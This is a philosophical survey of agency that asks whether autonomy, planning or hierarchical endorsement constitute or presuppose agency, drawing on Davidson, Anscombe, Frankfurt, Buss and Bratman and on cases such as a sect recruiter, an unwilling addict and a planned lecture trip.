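# Agency as distinct from autonomy, planning and hierarchical endorsement

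## What an agent is, and what it means to presuppose one

An agent is a being or system with the capacity to act, and agency is that capacity or its exercise. Philosophers of action study what this capacity consists of and how what an agent does differs from what merely happens to it. Biologists, lawyers and AI researchers also use the notion, often with a particular kind of agent in mind.

Attempts to explain agency often appeal to something richer than acting. On one account, an agent governs itself. On others, it makes plans, or it endorses some of its desires and wishes to be free of the rest. A critic can reply that only an agent could govern, plan or endorse anything, so these explanations presuppose an agent. Defenders deny this and hold that to be an agent just is to have the right sort of structure. Both sides rely on a prior notion of acting and on the word "presuppose", which can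 mean more than one thing.

### Doing something and having something happen

A woman's arm can go up because she raises it or because somebody else lifts it. An onlooker who saw only the arm might notice no difference. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains when we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* treats this question as the usual way into the subject.

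Ferrero points out in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency* that defining agency as "the capacity to act" explains hardly anything until someone says what acting is, and that the obvious alternatives are too broad. If agency were the power to make things happen, the sun would exercise it when it causes sunburn, and so would vinegar when it curdles milk. Ferrero therefore treats any short definition as a placeholder that identifies the topic until there is a proper account. Some cases, such as sneezes and compulsive behavior, will remain doubtful on any account.

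Most philosophers start from two claims that Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson made familiar, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard conception of action. The first is that intentional action is more basic than action, in that an event is an action just in case it is intentional under some description. The second is that acting intentionally is closely connected to acting for a reason. Suppose someone turns on a light and so alerts a burglar she doesn't know is there. She alerts him unintentionally, but alerting him is still her action because it is the same event as her turning on the light, which was intentional. Davidson used spilled coffee to distinguish unintentional actions from events that aren't actions at all. If a man intentionally empties his cup, believing it holds tea, he spills coffee unintentionally, but the spilling is still his action.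 If the coffee spills because a neighbour jogs his hand, the spilling is not his action.

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, identified intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. O'Brien's *Actions and questions* starts from this wording. Someone sawing a plank might reply that he is making a shelf. Anscombe allowed that the question still applies if he replies that he has no particular reason. It does not apply if he was unaware of doing the thing. Since one action has many descriptions, he can be aware of sawing a plank without being aware that he is sawing oak or that the plank is Smith's. Anscombe also denied that "intentional" names an extra feature that an action has at the time, so she disagrees with those who answer Wittgenstein by naming an inner ingredient.

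Davidson argued in 1963 that a person who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind, and that together these both make sense of the action and cause it. His best argument concerns people who have more reasons than they act on. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. He would also like a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it, but that is not why he goes. Either desire would make the trip sensible, but only the desire for a haircut explains it, and Davidson could see no way to mark this difference except to say that the desire for a haircut caused him to go. Some of his opponents answer that facts about what Larry would have done if Gus had stopped cutting hair mark the difference just as well and need not rest on causes.

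The standard theory of action comes from this. It says that an event is an action if the agent's mental states cause it in the right way. Later versions add an intention between the desire and the movement, because someone who wants clean teeth and believes a dentist can clean them still won't go to the dentist until she intends to. As a claim about agents, the theory is that a being has the capacity to act intentionally if and only if it is organised so that suitable beliefs, desires and intentions would cause suitable movements in the right way.

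### Causation in the wrong way

Those last four words matter, as an example from Davidson himself shows. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the very movement they gave him reason to make, but he has not acted.

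Philosophers call this basic deviance, and distinguish it from cases in which someone acts but the action goes wrong later. For example, a nephew driving off to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The nephew acted, and he killed the man he intended to kill, but he did not kill him intentionally. The climber is a bigger problem for the standard theory, because the mental causes are all present in his case and yet he does not act at all.

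Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Alfred Mele required the intention to be the proximate cause of the movement, so that no attack of nerves can come between them. Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and others added a condition of sensitivity. An agent who was letting go on purpose would have pulled harder if the rope had been sticky, and would have changed what he was doing if he had noticed a safety latch fastening the rope to his hips. The unnerved climber's fingers would have done the same thing regardless. Harry Frankfurt thought it a mistake to look only at what comes before a movement, and held that in action the movement is guided while it happens. Sensitivity and guidance seem more promising because they explain what was wrong with the slip instead of just ruling it out. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for a cause to produce an action, and came to regard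 the theory as stating only necessary conditions.

Others reject the causal theory altogether. Agent-causal theorists hold that the agent itself, a persisting thing rather than an event inside it, brings about the action, and some critics object that explaining action as events causing other events leaves the agent out. The causal theory is still the most widely held account. It describes acting without reference to self-government, long-range plans or attitudes towards one's own desires, so if it is even roughly right, a fairly simple creature could act.

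### The capacity, its exercise, and responsibility

Someone who is under anaesthetic, or whose arm jerks in a spasm, is an agent who is not acting at that moment. Ferrero distinguishes two uses of the word "agent" that explain this. It can name a kind of being, or it can name a role, the opposite of "patient", which the same being fills at some times and not at others. A being belongs to the kind because it has a certain capacity, and it fills the role when it exercises that capacity. Confusing the two leads to bad arguments. Doing one thing without planning it does not show that a person lacks the capacity to plan, and a single movement that looks purposeful does not show that the thing that moved is an agent.

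An agent also need not be answerable for what it does. A dog that chases a cyclist is acting, and may in some sense have reasons, but it doesn't grasp them as reasons, so it makes no sense to ask it to justify the chase. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, compares a cat with a child. The cat is stalking a pigeon when it sees a large dog, takes fright and retreats to lie in the sun. The child is reaching for an apple when her friend protests. She hesitates, thinks it would be wrong to take what belongs to her friend, and decides to leave it. On O'Brien's description, the cat does not judge that going on would be a mistake or see itself as having options. But both adjust what they are doing in pursuit of what they want, and O'Brien is inclined to count both as intentional agents, with the child in a narrower class within that broad category. Praise and blame apply only to the narrower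 class, so wanting to deny that something is to blame is a poor reason to deny that it acts.

### Three richer notions

Personal autonomy is governing oneself, so that one's motives have one's own authority behind them. Engineers also use "autonomy" to mean operational autonomy, the extent to which a system runs without human involvement. A thermostat can have a high degree of operational autonomy.

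Planning agency is agency organised over time by intentions that work as partial, stable plans. Michael Bratman's theory of it starts from the fact that people decide well in advance what to do and leave most of the details open.

Hierarchical endorsement is a higher-order attitude in favour of being moved to act by a given desire. Frankfurt used such attitudes to distinguish persons from other agents.

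Bratman and David Velleman try to explain what they regard as a fuller form of agency than the standard theory captures, which Bratman calls "full-blown agency". Ferrero calls the form distinctive of human beings "full-blooded" agency, and counts planning among its features. Someone who says that planning makes a thing an agent might therefore mean agents in general or only agents like us, and the claim could be true of agents like us but false of agents in general.

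### What "constitute" and "presuppose" mean

X constitutes agency if having X is what being an agent consists in. Davidson's theory shows how strong this claim is. The University of Notre Dame's notes on *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* begin with the condition that a person has a favourable attitude and a matching belief, and that these cause what she does. Every intentional action meets this condition, but so does the climber, who does not act intentionally. The account becomes constitutive, in the notes' terms, only if the attitude and belief must also cause the action in the right way, so that the condition fits intentional actions and nothing else. Even a perfect fit would not be enough if it were a coincidence, because whatever constitutes agency has to be what makes something an agent.

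X presupposes agency if only something that is already an agent can have X, or if one can explain X only by mentioning an agent. These are separate claims, and it is easy to argue for one and conclude the other.

A description can entail that someone is a driver without explaining what driving is. Being a good driver entails being a driver, but a good driver is someone who drives well, so the description would not help a person who did not know what driving was. Sitting at the controls of a car and directing it along the road also entails being a driver, and this description does explain what driving is. Suppose that everything that governs itself is an agent. Self-government might presuppose agency, as good driving presupposes driving, or it might explain what agency is, as directing the car explains what driving is. The critic of a constitutive account needs the first to be true, and the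 defender needs the second. The entailment holds in both cases, so it does not settle the dispute.

The two cases differ in the order of explanation. Driving comes before good driving because one has to know what driving is to say what good driving is, and not the reverse.

The order of existence, by contrast, concerns whether something has one feature only because it has another. A good driver is good at driving only because she drives, so in her case the two orders agree. But they can differ. We cannot explain what a steering wheel is without mentioning steering, yet a steering wheel can exist before anyone has steered with it. The driver example also shows that "already" does not have to mean "earlier". A learner could drive well on her first outing and become a driver and a good driver at the same time, and her being good would still depend on her driving.

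O'Brien makes a related distinction between two questions about the agent's part in intentional action. The first is what an agent must do for the action to be hers, whether that is controlling it, being its source or identifying with it. The second is what would have to exist for a creature to do any of that, and in particular whether events causing events would be enough. An argument about what our concepts require is not enough by itself to show what has to exist.

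It is also possible that neither the agent nor its activity comes first. On one picture of agency that Ferrero sketches, an agent keeps itself in existence by what it does, as an organism does by feeding and avoiding predators. The organism does not exist before its self-maintaining activity begins. If this picture fits agents in general, that activity always involves an agent but does not depend on one that exists independently of it. A critic who has shown only that some structure always comes with an agent has not ruled this out.

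Ferrero also remarks that questions about identification, self-governance and autonomy arise only where there is full-blooded agency. Taken strictly, this means that wherever such questions arise, there is an agent of the human sort. A defender of the constitutive view can accept that entailment without giving anything up, even though it would be natural to quote the remark in support of the critic.

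### The separation test

To apply the separation test, one looks for agents without X, and for X without an agent.

If an agent can lack X, then X is not necessary for agency, and being an agent cannot consist in having it. Philosophers already rely on findings of this kind. O'Brien observes that those who ask what makes an agent autonomous, free or morally responsible assume that some agents are not, or not fully. The usual examples are children, the more sophisticated animals and adults acting under duress. Finding X without an agent would show both that X is not sufficient for agency, which also defeats the constitutive claim, and that X can belong to something that is not an agent, so the critic and the defender would both be wrong.

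If no such cases turn up, little follows. For example, every driver has a weight, but having a weight is not what makes someone a driver. Even if X and agency always occurred together, that alone would not show which explains the other, or whether some third thing explains both.

The test is also only as reliable as the verdicts on its cases. A philosopher who thinks that agency consists in planning will not accept a bacterium as an example of an agent that makes no plans, because she will deny that it is an agent. Cases that both sides accept are much stronger evidence, which is why human beings who fail to govern themselves, or who act on the spur of the moment, matter so much to the argument. A person who acts on impulse acts without a plan, but she may still have the capacity to plan and not be exercising it. She is an example of an agent without that capacity only if she could not have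 made a plan.

A subtler difficulty comes from Ferrero's question about how the kinds of agency are related. They may form a series, in which human agency is the dog's agency with further powers added, or the further powers may transform the agency they are added to, so that a planner's acting is fundamentally different in kind from the dog's. If they transform it, the example of the dog still shows that agency in general does not require planning, but it leaves open whether human agency consists in planning.

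### The circularity test

We apply the circularity test by trying to describe X without mentioning an agent. Leaving out the word "agent" is not enough, because "choose", "decide" and "commit oneself" also presuppose one.

Anscombe tested her own account in much the same way. Her "Why?" was supposed to ask for a reason for acting, but she admitted, in a passage reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, that asking which sense of "Why?" she meant is the same as asking what a reason for acting is. Not every answer to "Why?" gives such a reason. Someone who knocked a cup off the table because he thought he saw a face at the window and jumped can also say why he did it, but he did not jump for a reason. She concluded that she had to find the difference without talking about acting, and in the following sections she described the range of answers that the question admits.

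A critic may claim that we can explain X only by mentioning an agent. We can test this by trying to explain X without mentioning one. If the attempt succeeds, the critic is wrong, but X still might not be what agency consists in. For example, we can describe a driver's weight without mentioning driving, but driving does not consist in having that weight. If the attempt fails, we cannot use X to explain from scratch what an agent is, because our explanation of X already mentions an agent.

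"So described" is an important restriction. In the 1950s and 60s A. I. Melden and others argued that desires cannot cause actions, because the two are logically connected and causes must be logically independent of their effects. Critics replied that this confuses things with their descriptions, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with sunburn. Damaged skin counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the burn is still a separate thing from the sun, and one could describe the damage without mentioning the sun. Similarly, the word "self-government" mentions a self, but it may be possible to describe what goes on in a self-governing creature without mentioning one. If an attempt to do so fails, that may show only that nobody has yet found the longer description.

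Some mentions of an agent are harmless. "The agent's beliefs" can usually become "the organism's beliefs" or "the system's beliefs" without loss. The agent is harder to remove from an account in which someone has to adopt a policy or take sides between two desires, if adopting and taking sides are themselves actions.

The standard theory must also pass this test. It would assume what it set out to explain if it defined the right way for a mental state to cause a movement as the way agents control what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the task as saying what the right way is without any unanalysed notion of control or agent-causation, and the appeal to sensitivity and feedback is an attempt to do so. Anyone who relies on the standard theory while criticising planning or endorsement as circular needs to explain the climber's case without such a notion too.

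Some philosophers think that no account of action in terms of simpler parts will ever succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Anscombe, in her later work, and Douglas Lavin among those who doubt the project. If they are right, even a true account of agency would fail the circularity test. That failure would count against the claim to have explained agency in terms that don't presuppose it, but not against the more modest claim that agency and self-government can only be explained together.

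## Autonomy and the actions of people who do not govern themselves

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* separates personal autonomy, or governing oneself, from moral autonomy, the capacity to give oneself the moral law. Philosophers usually trace moral autonomy to Immanuel Kant. A burglar could be personally autonomous while ignoring the moral law. This section does not cover operational autonomy or the biologists' sense of the word, which concerns organisms that maintain themselves.

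Self-government was first a political idea, and applying it to individuals creates a difficulty. When an army dictates to a president, there are two parties, each with its own point of view and its own power. Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund observe in *Personal Autonomy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) that there is no such division within a single person, because she is both the one who governs and the one who is governed. An account of autonomy therefore has to explain how some of her own motives can move her without her authority.

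### What the rival accounts imply about one woman

Suppose Hanna grew up in an isolated sect. The elders taught her that everyone outside it is lost, and they punished her for asking questions until she stopped. At thirty she is the sect's best recruiter. She can tell who at a bus station is lonely, she changes her pitch when it isn't working, and she is glad that she wants to recruit. Does she govern herself when she recruits?

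Hanna governs her action on the accounts that Buss and Westlund call coherentist. These accounts hold that an agent governs her action if and only if her motive is in harmony with some mental state that represents her point of view. Philosophers disagree about whether that state is her second-order volitions, her judgements about what is worth doing, her long-term plans or what she steadily cares about, but Hanna would pass on any of these versions. A strict coherentist doesn't ask where these attitudes came from or whether they are sensible. On this view, an addict who can't resist the drug is still autonomous if he has no objection to his addiction. The obvious worry is that a hypnotist could implant the approving attitude along with the desire it approves of.

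Other philosophers require an agent's motives, or the processes that produce them, to respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she is doing. Hanna responds very well to reasons about how to recruit but not at all to reasons against recruiting, so whether she governs herself depends on how wide the range must be. Most defenders of this view would presumably say that hers is too narrow. One rationale is that if she wants above all to do people good, and recruiting in fact harms them, then in a sense she has never authorised what she is doing. Buss and Westlund disagree. They argue that Othello, who kills Desdemona because he is wrong about her, would still have been the author of the killing if jealousy had made him incapable of seeing the truth. They think that denying this would require holding that nobody is responsible for acting on a character that outside forces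 gave him.

John Christman and Alfred Mele instead ask whether the agent can assess her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires, and change them if they fail that assessment. False beliefs do not disqualify her, but training that removed her ability to question her attitudes does. Hanna is therefore not autonomous on this view, and the elders in effect govern her. Christman adds a condition about how the agent came to have her motives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone brainwashed into having a desire, who is not autonomous with respect to it. It is hard to say which influences spoil a person's reasoning and which educate it without relying on the idea of self-government that the account was supposed to explain.

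Hanna's case is less special for an incompatibilist, who holds that we do not govern ourselves if earlier events beyond our control determine our motives. If such events determined Hanna's motives, she doesn't govern herself, and neither does a woman whose open-minded parents determined her motives just as firmly. Critics reply that removing the determining cause gives nobody extra control, because if nothing earlier settles Hanna's attitude, it is hard to see how she settles it.

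On relational accounts, an agent's autonomy depends on how other people have treated her and how this has affected her. Paul Benson and others hold that someone without self-respect or trust in her own judgement cannot form a point of view that is truly hers. This counts against Hanna's autonomy if the elders taught her to despise her own judgement, but perhaps not if they brought her up to feel like one of the chosen. On stronger, constitutively relational versions, an agent's external circumstances themselves partly determine whether she is autonomous. The chapter *Answerability* defends a view of this kind and discusses what its critics call the agency dilemma. The dilemma is that oppressive circumstances seem to undermine autonomy, yet telling people that their circumstances make them nonautonomous seems to erase their agency and disrespect what they value. The chapter responds by setting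 different conditions for autonomy, moral responsibility and having an authentic perspective as an agent, so Hanna could be responsible for her recruiting without being autonomous in it.

These accounts disagree about whether Hanna governs herself, but almost none of their defenders would deny that she recruits people. (Helen Steward is a partial exception, since she argues that if determinism were true nobody would really do anything.) One explanation is that we ask the two questions for different purposes. When Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin began the modern debate in the 1970s, they wanted to know, among other things, which decisions deserve protection from paternalistic interference. Anderson (2008), in *Disputing Autonomy*, complains that accounts like theirs treat autonomy as a metaphysical matter when it is really a normative and practical one. If Anderson is right, how others ought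 to treat Hanna's decisions partly determines whether she is autonomous, but not whether she acts.

### The argument from non-autonomous action

Cases like Hanna's suggest an argument that autonomy presupposes agency:

1. People sometimes fail to govern themselves.
2. Some of these failures are failures in how a person acts. She does something, and what is missing is her government of it.
3. So some actions are not autonomous.
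4. Whoever performs an action is an agent.
5. So someone can be an agent, and exercise her agency, without exercising autonomy.
6. To govern oneself is to act, or to direct one's actions, in a certain way, and we cannot say what that way is without mentioning an agent who acts.
7. So autonomy presupposes agency.

The steps in the argument up to the existence of agents who are not exercising autonomy are an instance of the separation test. If they work, they show that being an agent does not consist in exercising autonomy. The claim that we cannot describe self-government without mentioning an agent needs separate support, which examples of addicts or hypnotised people cannot provide. A coherentist can accept that some actions are non-autonomous and still try to describe self-government as a harmony among mental states, without mentioning anyone who harmonises them.

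The case for non-autonomous action rests mainly on the claim that some failures of self-government are failures in how a person acts. Garnett supports this claim in *Agency and Inner Freedom* by arguing that a self-governing agent simply governs herself, so that the thing that governs is the same as the thing it governs. Similarly, a self-fertilising plant fertilises itself without having a self that it fertilises. Garnett thinks philosophers are confused when, as they often do, they take self-government to mean government by the self, or by the true self, and then look for the part of the mind that deserves the name.

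An agent fails at self-government only if what she fails to govern belongs to her. Garnett, following Christine Korsgaard's use of Plato's comparison between a soul and a city, imagines a city whose fishermen keep breaking its treaties by fishing in foreign waters. This is a failure of self-government only because the fishermen are part of the city. If foreigners ignored the same orders, the city would lack power over them, but it would not be failing to govern itself. So if we say that a drinker's craving is alien to her and that she is a mere bystander when it moves her, we cannot also say that she fails to govern herself when she drinks.

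Critics have pressed a similar complaint against Kant. If people who let their inclinations decide are only being moved by outside forces, then immoral or irrational behaviour is never anyone's action. Garnett replies that this misreads Kant, who distinguished the capacity for choice from its autonomous exercise. Someone who takes up an inclination into a principle of action has chosen, and the deed is hers even if reason would condemn it. On Garnett's reading, Korsgaard, who holds that autonomy is essential to action, might avoid the complaint in a similar way, by counting even a badly constituted agent as the author of what she does.

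Garnett shows only that if people sometimes act without governing themselves, the motives they fail to govern must be their own. An opponent could accept this but claim that people who do not govern themselves are not acting at all. That claim is absurd about Hanna, but it has had serious defenders in the case of addiction.

### Addiction and the privileged part of the mind

The unwilling addict in the philosophical literature is a simplified figure, whom Garnett calls Jane. She wishes she were not an alcoholic and badly wants to do things that her drinking rules out, but in the end the urge to drink always moves her.

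Many accounts of autonomy explain Jane's case by picking out one part of her mind, such as her higher-order desires, her values or her best judgement, as the part that represents her. On these accounts, she governs herself when this part prevails and fails to when another motive defeats it. Buss argues that such accounts cannot describe this failure. Whittingham, in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, sets out the objection and extends it to every account with this structure. If Jane's values represent her and the craving defeats them, then something other than Jane has moved her arm. The account therefore implies that the movement was not her action, when it was meant to explain how she could act without autonomy. Buss and Westlund say that this groups the addict with someone with Tourette's syndrome, whose outbursts are not even voluntary.

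They argue that looking for a better part does not help either. People can distance themselves in thought from their highest-order desires, their plans and even their considered judgements. A woman may conclude that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption and still be unable to recognise herself in doing so. The desire to have power over one's own motives seems to be the only attitude from which nobody can be alienated. But if that desire is at work in everything such a person does, it is also at work when she fails to govern herself, so it cannot distinguish the actions in which she governs herself from those in which she does not.

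A defender might say that ownership comes in degrees, so that Jane's craving is, say, 20 per cent hers. Garnett compares her with one of five people pushing a car, who supplies a fifth of the effort. To find out whether outside forces control him, we have to look at his own contribution, which he may make quite freely. Similarly, Jane's small share in her drinking may be wholly independent, and we cannot tell whether she is unfree from the 80 per cent that is alien to her.

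A more promising view is that the privileged part settles whether Jane governs herself, but not whether she acts. John Hyman holds that an intentional action is one that manifests a desire. Jane's drinking manifests a desire of hers, so it is her action, but it is not autonomous because it goes against her values. Whittingham considers this reply and objects that the more we count other motives as the agent's own, the less reason we have to let one part alone determine when she governs herself. If the craving is hers too, why should it not count? The objection has some force, but it does not look fatal, because a motive may belong to an agent without being part of what governs her, just as Garnett's fishermen belong to the city without having a seat in its government. Mitchell-Yellin (2014) also resists Buss in *In Defense of the Platonic Model*, defending Gary Watson's account, which distinguishes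 what a person values from what moves her. Mitchell-Yellin answers the charges that endorsement theories confuse autonomous agency with agency as such, lead to a vicious regress, and misclassify actions.

Buss's criticism counts against any account that conflates autonomy with agency, but her own view of action is a problem for the argument from non-autonomous action. According to Whittingham, Buss holds that nobody acting intentionally can have the goal of doing what she prefers, all things considered, not to do. An addict may be against injecting herself in general and still think it best on this occasion, because she knows that she will eventually give in to the craving. If so, she acts intentionally and does what she prefers. If she is against injecting even on this occasion and it happens anyway, she has not acted intentionally, and Buss later extends this point to action in general.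 Buss and Westlund treat the addict who is merely weak-willed and drinks against her better judgement as authorising what she does, and so as governing herself at least minimally.

Each of these three addicts governs herself at least minimally when she acts. Buss and Westlund conclude more generally that when we try to state the minimum conditions for autonomy, we seem to end up stating the conditions for agency itself. If this were true in every case, every action would involve at least minimal autonomy.

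It is hard to believe, however, that a typical addict does not act. Whittingham mentions addicts who steal to pay for a drug. Such an addict has to find something worth taking, sell it and get to the dealer, and she will change her route if the police are about. The climber who lost his grip from nerves could not have adjusted in that way, and neither can someone having a tic. Buss and Westlund accept that the addict is responsive to reasons in a way that the person with Tourette's is not. They hesitate to treat this responsiveness as what distinguishes action, because then either animals without reason never act or acting from instinct is acting for reasons. But the kind of guidance that the climber's slip lacked does not require a grasp of reasons, and a cat stalking a pigeon has it. By that test, the addict acts most of the time, although there may be moments when she does not.

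### Coercion and brainwashing

A man who hands his wallet to an armed robber is plainly acting. He sees the gun, weighs the money against his life and decides sensibly. If the robber had prised his fingers open instead, he would have done nothing, and this is one of the clearest contrasts between acting and having something happen to you. It is less clear whether the man who hands over his wallet fails to govern himself. His motive fits his values and responds to an excellent reason, and he would endorse it if asked. Brixel argues that theories of freedom as autonomy go wrong here because they look for the unfreedom of coerced action in some defect in the victim's relation to himself, such as an impaired ability to set his own ends. The problem is the man's relation to the robber, and there need be nothing wrong with his relation to himself.

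Garnett distinguishes a positive sense of self-government, which concerns how a person or a state runs its own affairs, from a negative sense, which requires only that nobody else governs them. The man with the gun at his head lacks self-government in the negative sense. He clearly acts, but his case counts as action without autonomy only for those who think that autonomy includes independence from other people.

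A brainwashed person can act while under someone else's control. Garnett asks us to imagine that you hypnotise someone, against his will, into wanting to eat a lemon. When he eats it, he acts under your control. Garnett locates the outside force in the desire's history, since you are external to him even if the desire you gave him is not. The desire can be as much his as any other, which is why he is the one who is unfree when he acts on it. If the desire were foreign to him and the eating not really his, he would not be acting, and so would not be acting under your control.

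Hanna fits this description. The elders gave her the aim, and she pursues it intelligently and for reasons she can state. She acts without autonomy on accounts based on a person's own reasoning, and on most versions of the relational and reasons-responsive accounts. A coherentist will disagree that she lacks autonomy, but this disagreement does not affect whether she acts. Her case also avoids the difficulty about addiction, because she is not fighting her motives, which might tempt us to call her a bystander, or overriding her own better judgement.

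Someone under another's control may not be acting at all. Ferrero counts people under another's spell or authority among the unclear cases, because their agency is severely constrained but not bypassed, and it is hard to say whether they are agents, patients or both. The hypnotised man with a single implanted desire still has to find the lemon, peel it and stop if he chokes. A controller who supplied each decision would leave him much less to do, and one who worked his muscles directly would leave him nothing. He stops acting somewhere between the first case and the last, but the argument depends only on cases close to the first.

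### The authority that comes with being able to act

Buss and Westlund think that even someone like Hanna has an authority over herself that nobody can take away. They argue that to act, an agent must exercise her power to initiate her action, and nobody else can exercise that power for her. So when she forms an intention, she has to treat her own judgement about what to do as settling the matter, even if she judges that she should obey somebody else. If she challenged the authority of her own conclusions, they would stop being her conclusions about what to do. Her authority comes simply from the fact that she alone can initiate her actions, and she would have it in any society and under any law.

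This makes failures of self-government puzzling, since every agent seems to defer to herself whenever she acts. Buss and Westlund answer that her deference is "but the form of self-government". A president may hold office and sign every law while the generals decide what she signs. Similarly, Hanna makes up her own mind to approach the man at the bus station, and nobody else could do it for her, but the elders may have settled long ago what she would decide. In that case she authorises what she does, but the power behind her authorisation is not hers.

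The distinction helps the argument from non-autonomous action by explaining how a person can be fully involved in her action, deliberating and deciding, and still not govern it. Buss (2012), in *Autonomous Action*, goes further and rejects the common assumption that autonomous actions express the agent's agency more perfectly than other actions do, as if autonomous people were "super agents". She argues that autonomous people differ from others in the nonagential role they play in forming their intentions, a role that does not consist in doing anything. If she is right, giving Hanna more agency would not make her autonomous.

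But the distinction also gives the other side some support, because it implies that there is no agent without at least the form of self-government. Someone could conclude that having this form is part of being an agent. Buss and Westlund instead explain an agent's authority by her ability to act. Yet they also call this authority an essential feature of agency and say that without it an agent's judgements would no longer move her by her own power. That sounds more as if the ability and the authority occur together than as if one depends on the other, and their argument does not obviously decide between these readings.

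The argument also probably does not cover every agent, because it concerns beings that judge what to do and form intentions based on that judgement. O'Brien's cat makes no judgement about whether to go on hunting, so it can hardly defer to one. Buss and Westlund themselves say that most animals cannot distance themselves from their motives, and that rational agents with the same limitation would be incapable of self-government. So either the cat is not an agent, or the authority belongs only to agents who make up their minds.

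### Whether an agent must at least be able to govern itself

A defender of autonomy can object that Jane, Hanna and the man with the lemon are all human adults, and so belong to a kind of creature that can govern itself. None of them shows that there could be an agent without that ability. A different creature might have no standpoint from which it could back one impulse against another, so that the strongest always won. Its impulses would cause its body to move, but the defender can ask in what sense the movement would be the creature's own, rather than something its impulses brought about in it. On this objection, owning an action means being the sort of thing that could have taken charge of it, so a being with no capacity for self-government would own nothing it did.

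The natural reply concedes that an agent may need the capacity for self-government, but denies that it must exercise that capacity whenever it acts, just as someone with the capacity to act need not always be acting. This preserves the conclusion that acting does not consist in governing oneself, and it fits Jane well. It fits Hanna less clearly if the elders destroyed her ability to question what they taught her. A defender would have to say that she still has the ability in some remote form, or that she governs herself in the parts of her life the elders did not influence.

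This concession matters because, if every agent must be able to govern itself, a constitutive account can be revised to say that being an agent consists in having that capacity. The argument from non-autonomous action cannot rule out this revised account, because all its examples involve agents who have the capacity but fail to exercise it. Ruling it out would require examples of agents that lack the capacity altogether, and the most likely candidates are animals and very young children.

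Whether these candidates own what they do depends on what "own" means. Garnett quotes a distinction Richard Moran draws about obsessional thoughts. If a man feels alienated from such a thought, it is still his in the weak sense that it occurs in his psychological history and nobody else's. It is not his in a stronger sense, because it seems to come to him from outside. Similarly, an action could be a creature's own in the weak sense that the creature did it, rather than the wind or another animal, or in the strong sense that it has the creature's authority behind it. A being that cannot govern itself owns nothing in the strong sense, but that is close to being true by definition. The objection works only if such a being's actions are not its own in the weak sense, and there is much less reason to think so. When the cat creeps towards the pigeon, its desire for the bird and its perception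 of where the bird is guide its steps, and if the pigeon hops to the left, the cat turns left. It would be strange to say that the cat's impulses are stalking the pigeon and the cat is not.

Someone who still insists that agency requires the capacity for self-government can say that the cat stalks only in some lesser way, and that human action is different in kind because human beings could have stood back from it. That may well be true of full-blown agency. The capacity would then be part of being a human agent, but the cat would still be an agent without it.

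## Planning and the commitments that organise later action

Unlike a cat stalking a pigeon, people often decide now what to do days later, and Michael Bratman built his theory of intention on this ability. His *Two Faces of Intention* rejects the view that intending to do something is just having suitable desires and beliefs. His 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* treats an intention as a distinct kind of mental state and explains it by the role it plays between deciding and acting.

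### A lecture on Friday

On Monday Nadia, who teaches history in Leeds, decides to accept an invitation to lecture in Bristol on Friday afternoon. Before deciding, she wanted to give the lecture but also wanted a quiet week, and neither desire settled whether she would go. Her intention to go settles that, so she can now plan how to get there.

At this stage Nadia has no train ticket, no slides and nowhere to sleep. Her plan is partial, as Bratman thinks most plans are at first. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) says that such plans settle practical issues, pose problems about means, filter the possible solutions and guide action. Nadia's plan poses the problem of getting to Bristol by two o'clock, and on Wednesday she fills in the plan by deciding on the 8.15 train. Plans are also hierarchical, with intentions about means beneath intentions about ends. If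 she later swaps the train for a coach, she still intends to lecture. Bratman's example is a student who changes from criminal law to tort law while still planning to earn a law degree.

On Tuesday a colleague invites Nadia to lunch in Leeds on Friday. She would enjoy it, but she couldn't have lunch there and be in Bristol by two, so her intention to attend the lecture filters out the lunch before she weighs the two. A concert in Bristol on Friday evening is compatible with the lecture, so she can consider it on its merits. The intention determines which options she compares, rather than simply adding to the reasons she had on Monday for going to Bristol.

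Three norms apply to plans, according to Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*.

- Consistency: it must be possible for Nadia to carry out all her plans together if her beliefs are true. She can want to see her son's school play in Leeds on Friday afternoon as well as wanting to lecture, but she can't rationally intend both.
- Means-end coherence: suppose she intends to lecture and believes that she will get there only if she now decides to book a seat. She is then irrational if she keeps the intention to lecture and doesn't intend to book. She can put this right either by deciding to book or by giving up the lecture.
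- Stability: she needs some special reason to reopen the question. A grey morning is not enough, though a rail strike might be.

On Friday, if the intention has survived and she sees that it is time to leave, it controls what she does.

The demand for consistency also separates intending something from merely aiming at it. Bratman imagines an ambidextrous man who plays two video games at once, trying to hit a target with a missile in each. He knows that the machines will not let him hit both. Trying for each is sensible, and if he skilfully hits one, Bratman thinks he hits it intentionally. But he can't have intended to hit it, because he would then have had to intend to hit the other too, and those intentions would be inconsistent. A person can therefore pursue a goal and reach it intentionally without having planned to reach it. In the doctoral thesis *Action, Reason and Will*, Ally (2025)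 replies that the player intentionally tries to hit the target, but has too little control over the missile for the hit itself to be intentional.

### Reasons for keeping to a plan

Bratman's first defence of these norms appealed to the limits of the human mind. Nobody can reconsider everything all the time, and a student who has decided to study for two hours doesn't have to keep considering whether to see a film or go to the gym instead. Plans also let people rely on one another. Nadia's hosts, for example, can book a hall because she has made up her mind.

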